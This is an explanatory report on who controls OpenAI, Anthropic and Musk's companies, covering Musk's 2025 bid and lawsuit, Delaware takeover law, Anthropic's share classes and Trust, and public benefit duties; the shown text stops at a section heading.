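The nonprofit received a 26 percent stake when OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The stake was worth about $130 billion, a third more than Musk's group had offered eight months earlier, and by May 2026 Courthouse News put the nonprofit's assets at $200 billion. The directors' refusal therefore looks good in hindsight, though nearly all of the gain came from the rise in OpenAI's valuation. The nonprofit's share ended up close to the quarter that the press had reported before the bid, so it is hard to argue that Musk's offer won it a much larger stake. The two amounts also aren't directly comparable,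 because Musk's group would have acquired the power to choose OpenAI's directors, while the nonprofit kept that power in October and got the shares as well. Musk's bid was in cash, however, and the nonprofit could not quickly sell $130 billion of unlisted shares without lowering their price.

Within hours of the bid, Altman offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. Musk had bought the company for $44 billion in 2022 and renamed it X. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected Musk's bid on February 14. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was "not for sale" and called the bid Musk's latest attempt to disrupt his competition. Taylor had also chaired Twitter's board when it sold that company to Musk.

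In April 2025 OpenAI countersued Musk, calling the offer a sham meant to frighten investors and obstruct the restructuring. Some evidence supported this. Musk had promised to withdraw the bid if the conversion stopped, and he was offering to transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to his own investors while asking a court to rule that they should not pass into private hands. But the letter named a price and real investors, and Musk could have wanted both to buy OpenAI and to obstruct its restructuring. The bid could serve his interests whether or not he expected it to succeed. If the directors accepted, his group would control OpenAI, and if they refused, the bid would still make it harder for them to accept a low price from anyone else. The judge allowed OpenAI's claim to proceed in August 2025, which meant only that it was adequately pleaded. The jury that heard Musk's own claims in 2026 did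 not decide whether the bid was genuine.

### When the law lets a board refuse

Taken together, Delaware rulings on how boards may respond to takeovers do not support Engadget's suggestion that the bid would probably have triggered a "Revlon moment" if OpenAI had been an ordinary listed company. In a Revlon moment, named after one of those rulings, directors can be forced to sell to the highest bidder.

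*Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985) set Delaware's basic test for how a board may resist a takeover. Mesa offered cash for enough of the oil company Unocal's shares to gain a majority, and planned to pay the remaining shareholders in risky debt. Shareholders therefore had a reason to sell even if they thought the price was too low, because those who waited might get something worse. Unocal's board responded by offering to buy back shares at a higher price from everyone except Mesa. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld this defense, ruling that directors who resist a bid must show that they had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company and that their response was reasonable in relation to that threat. The test is stricter than the ordinary business judgment rule because directors facing a bid may be protecting their own jobs, but directors who meet it can still refuse a bid.

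The following year, in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes*, the same court decided when that freedom ends. Revlon, a cosmetics company, had fought off repeated bids from Pantry Pride and then agreed to sell itself to an investment firm, Forstmann Little. Its directors gave Forstmann an option to buy two valuable divisions cheaply if another bidder won, which discouraged Pantry Pride from bidding higher. The court struck down the option, holding that once the directors had decided to break up and sell the company, they had to get shareholders the best price and could no longer favour one buyer for other reasons. This duty arose from the board's decision to sell, not from Pantry Pride's first offer.

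In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), the publisher Time had agreed to merge with Warner Communications when Paramount offered $175 a share for Time in cash, and later $200. Time's directors rejected both offers and restructured the Warner deal so that their shareholders would not get to vote on it. The court allowed this because directors do not have to abandon a long-term plan for a quick gain to shareholders unless the plan clearly has no basis. Paramount lost again in a 1994 case brought by the television retailer QVC. The court held that a board selling control to a single buyer must seek the best price, since the other shareholders will never again have control to sell. The Airgas ruling of 2011 went further than *Time* in the board's favour by allowing a board to use a poison pill to block even an all-cash offer.

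An ordinary company in OpenAI's position could therefore have refused $97.4 billion. Its directors would have needed a record showing that they had considered the offer and taken advice on why the price was too low or why the buyer would harm their plans. OpenAI's valuation soon provided grounds for arguing that the price was too low.

Engadget's claim is stronger if it rests on OpenAI's restructuring. The nonprofit was already planning to give up control of the commercial company, and a board that has decided to sell control cannot ignore a higher bidder. But *Revlon* protects the shareholders of the company being sold, and OpenAI's plan would have divided the shares among Microsoft, employees and many other investors, with no single buyer taking over. The court in the QVC case treated Time's merger differently from a sale of control partly because no one person would control the merged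 company. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a public market. A shareholder of an ordinary company might have had an arguable case, but it would have depended on the restructuring, not the size of Musk's bid.

The nonprofit had no shareholders who could demand the best price. A charity's directors owe their duties to its purpose, which gives them more freedom than a company's directors to refuse a sale. They may turn down the highest bidder if they believe in good faith that the sale would damage that purpose. If they do sell, they have less freedom than a company's directors to accept a low price, because they must get fair value and be especially careful when the buyers include the charity's own insiders. State attorneys general enforce these duties on the public's behalf.

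Whether the directors should have refused is a separate question. With $97.4 billion in cash, the nonprofit could have paid for more safety research than any other charity in the world. The legal control it would have sold was also arguably of doubtful value, since it had achieved so little in November 2023. But the money would not have given the nonprofit any say over what OpenAI released. Musk said he wanted to make OpenAI an "open-source, safety-focused force for good" again, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later withdraw them. The buyers would also have been investors in a competing AI company. If the nonprofit pursues its mission mainly by controlling OpenAI, no amount of money can fully replace that control.

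### The lawsuit as a second route to control

Musk had already sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, a binding obligation to use gifts for a stated charitable purpose. He accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman to lose their positions, and OpenAI to dismantle its for-profit company.

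None of this would have given Musk a seat on the board or a share of the company, and the nonprofit's remaining directors would have chosen Altman's successor. But a judge acting at the request of a competitor's owner would have removed the two people most responsible for running OpenAI and cancelled the structure through which it had raised about $175 billion. That could be nearly as useful to a rival as control. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell University professor quoted by Invezz, said the verdict had avoided a "potentially chaotic outcome" that could have challenged OpenAI's commercial structure and partnership with Microsoft.

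The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted both to profit from OpenAI and to control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman told jurors that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty. They also argued that OpenAI had turned the nonprofit into a shell by moving its staff and intellectual property into the commercial company, and that Altman and Brockman had grown rich or powerful from it. Brockman disclosed a stake worth about $30 billion.

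On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury found that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

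The emails from 2017 and 2018 weakened Musk's case here. OpenAI used them to argue that he had known about plans for a for-profit company for years and had tried to create one himself. Musk's side maintained that the serious betrayal came later, particularly in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, in their view, OpenAI abandoned its commitments to safety and to sharing its technology openly. The jurors evidently thought he had known enough to sue much earlier.

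They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken such a trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that the money had come without conditions, so Musk had nothing to enforce. In the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the legal scholars Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray point out that a ruling on a time limit does not show "whether the complaint was right". They add that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits. A donor may learn of a problem too late, or may have motives of his own. Musk had a competing company, and OpenAI's lawyers made that a large part of their defence.

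Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, because the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities". In July 2026 International Business Times Australia reported only that he had vowed to appeal. By then xAI had taken a separate case to the same court, after a lower court had dismissed it twice. In that case, xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres by hiring xAI's staff.

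An appeal against the May verdict is unlikely to succeed, because the jury's finding about when Musk knew enough to sue is one of fact, which appeals courts rarely overturn. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot. Andhov and Murray expect the appeals court to consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps about when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won on that point, he would normally still have to prove the claims that the jury did not decide. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are better placed to challenge the nonprofit's conduct, because they do not need to show that they gave it money or that it made promises to them.

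### Are open hostile bids mainly for small companies?

In 2026, Rezolve Ai, which sells AI software to retailers, made a more conventional hostile bid for Commerce.com (formerly BigCommerce), a listed company whose software runs online shops. On February 22, Rezolve privately offered one of its own shares for each Commerce.com share. Commerce.com's board unanimously refused. According to *Commerce.com Board of Directors Comments on Unsolicited Proposal from Rezolve Ai* (2026), the offer was worth 29 percent less than Commerce.com's share price.

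On April 8 Rezolve took a worse offer directly to Commerce.com's shareholders: one Rezolve share for every two of their shares. Rezolve's stock had closed at $2.88 the day before, so the offer valued each Commerce.com share at $1.44, 47 percent below its market price. In an open letter, Rezolve Ai (2026) argued that Wall Street valued Rezolve's stock at $11, which would make the offer worth $5.50. It accused Commerce.com's directors of destroying wealth and pointed out that the company had lost over 96 percent of its value since listing in 2020. Rezolve's chief executive, Daniel Wagner, told shareholders that by refusing to talk, the directors "did not just ignore us. They ignored you," according to Bloomberg's *Rezolve to Make Hostile Bid for Commerce.com as Talks Fail* (2026).

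The letter was weak because shareholders who believed the $11 figure could sell their Commerce.com shares and buy Rezolve's for $2.88. They would have ended up with nearly twice as many Rezolve shares as the offer gave them.

Commerce.com's board adopted a poison pill within a week. *Commerce.com Adopts Limited Duration Stockholder Rights Plan* (2026) sets out the terms. The pill expires in April 2027 and takes effect if a buyer reaches 10 percent of the stock, or 20 percent for a passive institutional investor. Each right held by the other shareholders would then buy $26 worth of stock for $13. At a share price of $2.60, slightly below the price in April 2026, each right would buy ten new shares. If the company had 100 shares and a bidder held 10 of them, the other holders could buy 900 more, which would cut the bidder's stake from 10 percent to 1 percent.

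Rezolve did not get control. On August 6 Commerce.com reported almost no growth in revenue and lowered its forecasts, and its shares fell by about a third in early trading, to $2.24. Rezolve Ai (2026) said this proved the board wrong, but announced no new offer and warned that any future one would have to reflect Commerce.com's weaker position. The board's decision still looks defensible, because even after the fall a Commerce.com share was worth more than either of Rezolve's offers had been on the day it was made.

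*Commerce Announces Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026) gives an average of 82.6 million shares for the quarter, which puts the company's market value at about $185 million. OpenAI, at $852 billion, was worth about 4,600 times as much. Hostile bidders do sometimes pursue large companies. Broadcom offered $117 billion for the chipmaker Qualcomm and ran a proxy fight for its board before President Trump blocked the purchase in 2018. Musk's purchase of Twitter also began as an unwanted offer, and the board adopted a poison pill before agreeing to sell.

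Twitter, Qualcomm and Commerce.com all had voting shares that anyone could buy, and no holder had enough votes to refuse a bid alone. Few leading AI developers are this open to a bidder. Buying shares would not give anyone control of OpenAI or Anthropic, and Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX. The founders of Google and Meta hold shares with extra votes. Microsoft and Nvidia have ordinary one-vote shares and no controlling shareholder, but each is worth trillions of dollars, more than almost any buyer could raise. The companies exposed to a hostile bid are therefore mostly smaller listed firms that apply AI to a particular business, as Commerce.com does. A takeover of one of these firms can matter a great deal to its staff and customers, but it would seldom affect decisions about whether to train or release the most capable models.

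## Who chooses the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic now?

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation chooses every director of OpenAI's commercial company. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. A trust chooses four of its seven directors, and the company's seven founders have enough votes to fill the other three seats. Investors have supplied nearly all of both companies' money but cannot elect a majority of either board.

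### OpenAI's nonprofit after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law and nonprofits, says this arrangement offers stronger protection than the earlier plan, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

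The Foundation controls the board through a right to appoint and remove directors, which is separate from its 26 percent stake. A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms that this right covers every seat. The stake alone would be too small to win an ordinary election against united opposition. If OpenAI issued enough new shares to cut the stake to 10 percent, the Foundation would still choose the whole board.

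The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for several commitments. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily balance its mission with shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. The Foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release.

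Enforcing these undertakings depends mainly on the two attorneys general. Voters elect both of them, and a successor with other priorities could ignore a breach. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a breach. Aprill points out that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it does not have to publish much.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the commercial company's board. If the Foundation had wanted to remove the company's directors for neglecting the mission, most of the voters would have been judging their own conduct. Aprill worries that directors who serve on both boards will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

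The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. He sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can observe the company's board meetings and receives the same papers as its directors. Delaware's conditions required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. In September 2026, a month before that deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback. He is also a non-voting observer of the company's board and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

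Kolter and Christiano can see the same information as the company's directors and can vote on the board that appoints them. They can raise concerns more easily than they can remove a director, because for that they would need support from colleagues, most of whom sit on both boards.

Some overlap is useful because a Foundation board with no members inside the company could be as badly informed as the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, who complained that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Observer seats let directors get this information without owing a duty to the company's shareholders. The Foundation could appoint more directors in Kolter's position, and Delaware's conditions allow more than two.

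### What a stock market listing could change at OpenAI

A stock market listing, which OpenAI has been planning for 2027, would not by itself give investors a vote on directors. New shares would shrink the Foundation's stake but would not affect its right to appoint directors. OpenAI would also have to describe its charter and the Foundation's rights in detail in a prospectus, which would address part of Aprill's complaint about secrecy.

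A public listing would probably increase the financial pressure on directors. Most of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, so a decision to delay a model could reduce the Foundation's grant budget within hours of being announced. A listing would also let the Foundation gradually sell some of its shares and invest the money elsewhere, so that it depended less on OpenAI's share price. It could still appoint every director after those sales.

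The bigger risk is that OpenAI changes its charter before it lists, as Anthropic did. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and finds that the first left control with the trust and included no special share for the founders. A later draft added the share that now gives the founders a majority of the general vote. To make a similar change, OpenAI would have to tell Delaware's attorney general in advance, and the Foundation's directors would have to accept it.

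### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's 2026 prospectus sets out five classes of common stock. This structure separates the right to share in the company's profits from the right to vote, and divides voting rights by subject.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | Yes | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
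| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Votes on limited matters |

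Non-voting Class N shares become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Amazon cannot vote its stake, but it could sell the stake to an unaffiliated buyer who could. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Because these shares are non-voting, the company cannot vote in its own elections through the fund.

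Founder LLC's members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

### What the founders' 50.1 percent decides

The founders' single share has 501 votes for every 499 that Class A shareholders hold, so its number of votes grows automatically if Anthropic issues more Class A stock. Unlike founders with ten-vote shares, Anthropic's founders cannot lose their majority by selling or giving away stock. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98 percent and still have a say over the controlling vote.

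Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to use the share. Any four can therefore determine the result of a general shareholder vote, although some decisions need a higher threshold. No founder, including Dario Amodei, can do so alone, so power is spread more widely than at SpaceX, where Musk has most of the votes. But the seven have worked together for years. The prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

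According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes, provided enough members take part. The seven founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no, so this rule would matter mainly if some abstained or if departures left an even number. In a deadlock, the founders would still have influence through their personal Class A shares. Financial Express puts each founder's holding after the listing at about 3.2 percent of Class A, or 1.6 percent of all general votes. Together the seven own roughly 22 percent of Class A.

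In general votes, shareholders fill the three seats that the Trust does not control and approve steps such as mergers. They do not vote on when to release a model or whether to dismiss the chief executive.

### Who fills Anthropic's seven board seats

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), shortly before the listing, holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Outside investors with voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chose the other four. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, held three of those seats. The fourth was empty because the software executive Jay Kreps had resigned in May.

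Since the listing, the Trust has kept its right to four seats, and shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote. Outside investors can no longer fill any seat without the founders' agreement. Razavi can remain a director only if the founders continue to support her or fail to agree on a vote.

The empty seat left the Trust without a majority, because it had chosen only three of the six directors in office and shareholders had chosen the other three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The Amodeis and Razavi could therefore have defeated the Trust's three directors in an ordinary dispute over strategy. They could not have relied on this rule in a vote on dismissing Dario Amodei, who would have had an obvious conflict. The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by appointing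 a fourth director, but it had left the seat empty for about five months when loops described the board in October.

The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly but acts through the directors it elects and removes, according to NDTV Profit. If those directors refused to dismiss Amodei, the trustees could replace them with people who would, but this would take longer than a board vote and require finding willing candidates. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule giving the board the final word on releasing a dangerous model. The board still has that authority under Delaware's general rule, but it can delegate the decision to the chief executive and may learn of the decision late.

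### How the founders and employees can override the Trust

thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if they have the employees with them. The idea is not entirely new. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The charter in force just before the listing contained no override procedure, according to loops. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's agreement and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. loops inferred that the override must be in the separate trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement or a voting agreement that might limit how the Trust uses its share. Without these documents, outsiders could not tell how many votes an override needed or how quickly it could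 happen.

Class E gives employees a formal role in such decisions. According to thezvi, an employee's Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. Early employees who received the most stock are therefore likely to have the most influence, if they have pledged much of it. The pledge reduces their personal gain from a higher share price, but a higher price still benefits those who want to give more to charity.

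If Anthropic's trustees decided the founders had stopped taking safety seriously and installed directors who dismissed Dario Amodei, the staff could threaten to leave. OpenAI's staff reversed a similar decision that way in 2023. Anthropic's staff could also vote with the founders to strip the Trust of its power. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) calls the outcome of such a conflict one of the murkier parts of the structure.

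There is a reasonable case for an override, because five unpaid or modestly paid outsiders could misjudge a technical question, or a hostile group could gain a majority among them, and nobody outside the Trust could vote them out. Requiring both the founders and the employees to agree is also safer than letting the founders act alone. However, the Trust is most needed when the founders and employees share a mistaken belief, perhaps because they all benefit from it, and that is when the override would be easiest to use.

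### The trustees and how they are chosen

The Trust has five seats, and four were filled when Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined on October 21, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

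Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Only Shah remains from the original five trustees. Two of the others, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, left when Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined. Cuéllar was no longer a trustee by late October. Bernanke and Stubbs had each served less than six months when Anthropic listed.

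Anthropic describes the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". thezvi thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees built a career in AI safety, which supports this view. Their main power is to choose directors, so they do not have to judge individual models themselves. But they need to recognise when directors have accepted poor advice about a model, and without expertise of their own they must rely on advisers, some of whom may work for Anthropic.

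### What happens as the founders leave

The founders' share has no expiry date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it, according to Libnanews' account of the final prospectus. The total delay is about 18 months. The Los Angeles Times, writing about the October version, put it at about three years. Dissolving Founder LLC would also end the arrangement.

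Five of the seven founders would therefore have to leave before the process started. thezvi expects the founders to keep control beyond the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will surpass human abilities. If that is right, the rules for a later Anthropic may matter less than today's rules.

Once the founders' share expires, Class A shareholders fill the three seats that the Trust does not control and decide other general questions. Class E would expire at the same time, ending the employees' special votes. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust would continue to elect the majority of the board and would then be the strongest body in the company.

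Anthropic plans to stagger its board at that stage, KSL reports. If one of the shareholders' three seats came up for election each year, an investor with every Class A vote would need three annual meetings to fill them all. This would slow a buyer, but the Trust's majority would be a much bigger obstacle.

### What could a buyer of every listed share change?

In a hypothetical takeover of Anthropic, a single buyer acquires every Class A share, including those owned by founders and employees. In the OpenAI case, the company has listed, the Foundation keeps its 26 percent, and the buyer acquires the rest. This scenario also assumes that OpenAI's listed shares carry votes on mergers and charter changes, and that neither company changes its present appointment rights.

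| What the buyer might want to do | Anthropic now | Anthropic after the founders' share ends | OpenAI after a listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elect a majority of directors | No, the Trust does | No, the Trust does | No, the Foundation does |
| Elect the other directors | Only if the founders deadlock | Yes, three of seven | No, the Foundation elects them all |
| Dismiss the chief executive | No | No | No |
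| Force a merger | No | No | No |
| Block a merger that the board supports | No, if the founders vote for it | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite the charter alone | No | No | No |
| Sue over the public benefit duty | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The buyer of Anthropic's shares would have 49.9 percent of the general vote and would lose every contest against a united majority of founders. It also could not stop a merger, as a very large shareholder usually can. However, Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm that class's special rights, so the buyer could block some changes aimed at Class A.

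If the founders split, their share of the vote would follow the Class A votes. The buyer would hold all of those and so would win the three general seats, but the Trust's directors would still be the majority. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus warns that the structure may discourage unwanted mergers, tender offers and attempts to remove directors. On these figures the warning is understated, because a hostile tender offer could succeed completely and still leave the buyer without control.

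A buyer with 74 percent of OpenAI's shares could block more decisions but could not appoint any directors. It could refuse to approve a merger, although only directors chosen by the Foundation could propose one. To change who runs the company, the buyer would still have to persuade the Foundation, which Musk failed to do in 2025.

The buyer could not order either company to release a model or dismiss a safety team. But the charters do not protect the boards from financial pressure. The buyer could refuse to buy new shares when the company needed capital, or sell its holding and drive down the value of employees' stock.

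### What public benefit law requires and who can enforce it

Both companies are public benefit corporations. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't rank a company's purpose above or below shareholders' returns, so a board could defend delaying a model for safety reasons or releasing it because the revenue would pay for safety research.

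The legal test for meeting this duty is lenient. A plaintiff would have to challenge how the board made its decision or show that the decision was almost impossible to defend. Under Delaware law, directors also owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company's purpose concerns them. Someone harmed by an AI system may have an ordinary claim for the injury but cannot sue to make the board follow the company's stated purpose.

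That leaves shareholders, who need a 2 percent stake to sue an unlisted company. The Los Angeles Times gives $2 trillion as a high estimate of Anthropic's value, which would make that stake worth $40 billion. Anthropic's listing cut the requirement to $2 million of stock, so many more investors can sue, and a listing would do the same at OpenAI.

Most shareholders with $2 million of stock bought it to make money, however, and are more likely to complain that the board was too cautious than too reckless. A group of safety advocates could buy enough stock to sue, but they would face the same lenient standard. The Trust probably couldn't bring this kind of case, since it holds one share with no market value. It doesn't need to, because it can replace directors without going to court.

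The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose. Delaware's default rules do not require it to publish the report or have it independently audited. They also allow a company to give up its public benefit status by amending its charter, which requires the board's approval and a majority of the votes. Unless Anthropic's charter requires a larger majority, its founders could carry that vote by themselves, but they would first need approval from the board, where the Trust chooses most directors.

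The law protects directors who put safety above profit, but the public cannot easily use it to make unwilling directors do so. Investors would struggle to argue that Anthropic's board broke its duty by putting safety first, especially as the prospectus warned them that the company might delay or abandon profitable opportunities. OpenAI's undertaking to consider only its mission on safety questions is more demanding, and the attorneys general can enforce it without owning any shares.

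### Will profit take over anyway?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way takeovers can push a company towards pure profit-seeking even when its shareholders have moral objections. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 because it gives up some profit to avoid harming others, and would be worth $120 if it stopped. A bidder offers $110. Each small shareholder gains $10 a share by selling and knows that their own decision will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds. Most sell, and the new owner ignores the harm, although the shareholders might have voted against that result.

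A tender offer cannot produce this result at OpenAI or Anthropic, because the shares do not bring control of the board. In 2025 the Harvard Law Review argued that both companies' unusual structures might still not keep the profit motive from regaining influence. The pressure can come from people the company depends on, including employees who own stock and investors who finance its computing power. The best evidence for this argument is how quickly OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023.

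Anthropic has large computing contracts and, according to the Los Angeles Times, owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Its five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop spending at any time. If a safety decision kept a new model off the market for a year, Anthropic would still owe the cloud companies, which also have considerable leverage over it.

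Anthropic could survive a delay of several months without asking investors for anything. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and thezvi considers the business profitable by the measures that matter most. OpenAI's old board had no comparable reserve. A delay that pushed Anthropic out of the group of leading developers would be much harder to withstand, because Anthropic made its long-term commitments on the assumption of rapid growth.

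thezvi also criticises the prospectus for playing down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic does not plan to slow down the development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does too. A prospectus is weak evidence of what a board would do in a crisis, since lawyers write it for investors and regulators. There is also a serious argument that one company's pause would simply let less careful rivals take the lead. The difficulty is that this argument is available whenever caution is expensive, and the trustees would have to judge when it was true and when it was only convenient.

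The Los Angeles Times compares Anthropic's purpose to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Within eight years of Google's stock market listing, US regulators had twice accused it of violating users' privacy, and it settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing. Google's founders had extra votes throughout that period, so no hostile bidder or rebellious shareholder forced them to depart from the motto. The comparison is weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave, but it suggests that founders who cannot be removed may still change their conduct to suit the business they have built. Google had no body like the Trust that could replace most of its directors.

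Critics also doubt that overseers will act against the people they depend on. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the company is still consulted about new ones. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Much of what trustees know about the company's models presumably comes from the company. The directors they appoint are less detached from the company than the trustees are. Hastings, for example, holds a small number of Anthropic shares, and a charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the listing.

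Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, which is a real safeguard, and they do not need the company's approval to keep their seats, because other trustees vote on their terms. Hastings cannot take back money he has given to a charitable fund. Frazier acknowledges that founders may also be protecting the mission when they choose people likely to share their commitment to safety. But those people may be slow to recognise that the founders have changed. OpenAI's Foundation faces a more direct conflict, because most of its directors also sit on the commercial company's board and nearly all of its wealth depends on the company's success.

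In *Anthropic Börsengang zeigt, warum Governance gerade bei KI-Unternehmen besonders wichtig ist* (Riddick), a director of sustainable investing at the asset manager Aberdeen accepts that protection from shareholders may be justified at a company developing advanced AI. He argues that the company should then tell investors who interprets its mission and what happens if that interpretation proves wrong. Publishing the trust agreement and the voting agreement would answer much of what he asks. It would also show employees and the public, before any dispute, how many people would have to agree to take away the Trust's power.

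## What happens when a founder cannot be voted out?

Musk has more than 80 percent of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI, and under SpaceX's charter nobody can dismiss him as chief executive without his consent. At Tesla, which is developing humanoid robots, he has about a fifth of the votes, so the other shareholders could replace him. The two companies are negotiating a merger that would probably give him a majority of the votes at both.

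### How X and xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk combined three of his companies through two share swaps in less than a year. On March 28, 2025, xAI bought the social network X in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, as Ortutay (2025) reported in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, whose investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which gave xAI's investors about a fifth of the combined company.

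Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller each time, so no independent buyer tested the prices. Fortune (2026) reported that in November 2025 more Tesla shareholders voted for investing in xAI than against it, though many abstained, and that two months later Tesla disclosed it had invested $2 billion. After the merger Tesla held less than 1 percent of SpaceX.

The purchase of xAI also gave SpaceX very large data centres. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 AI chips for $1.25 billion a month, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). After the first three months, either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Musk's control of SpaceX therefore gives him some power over a competitor's supply of computing.

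### Why only Musk can dismiss Musk

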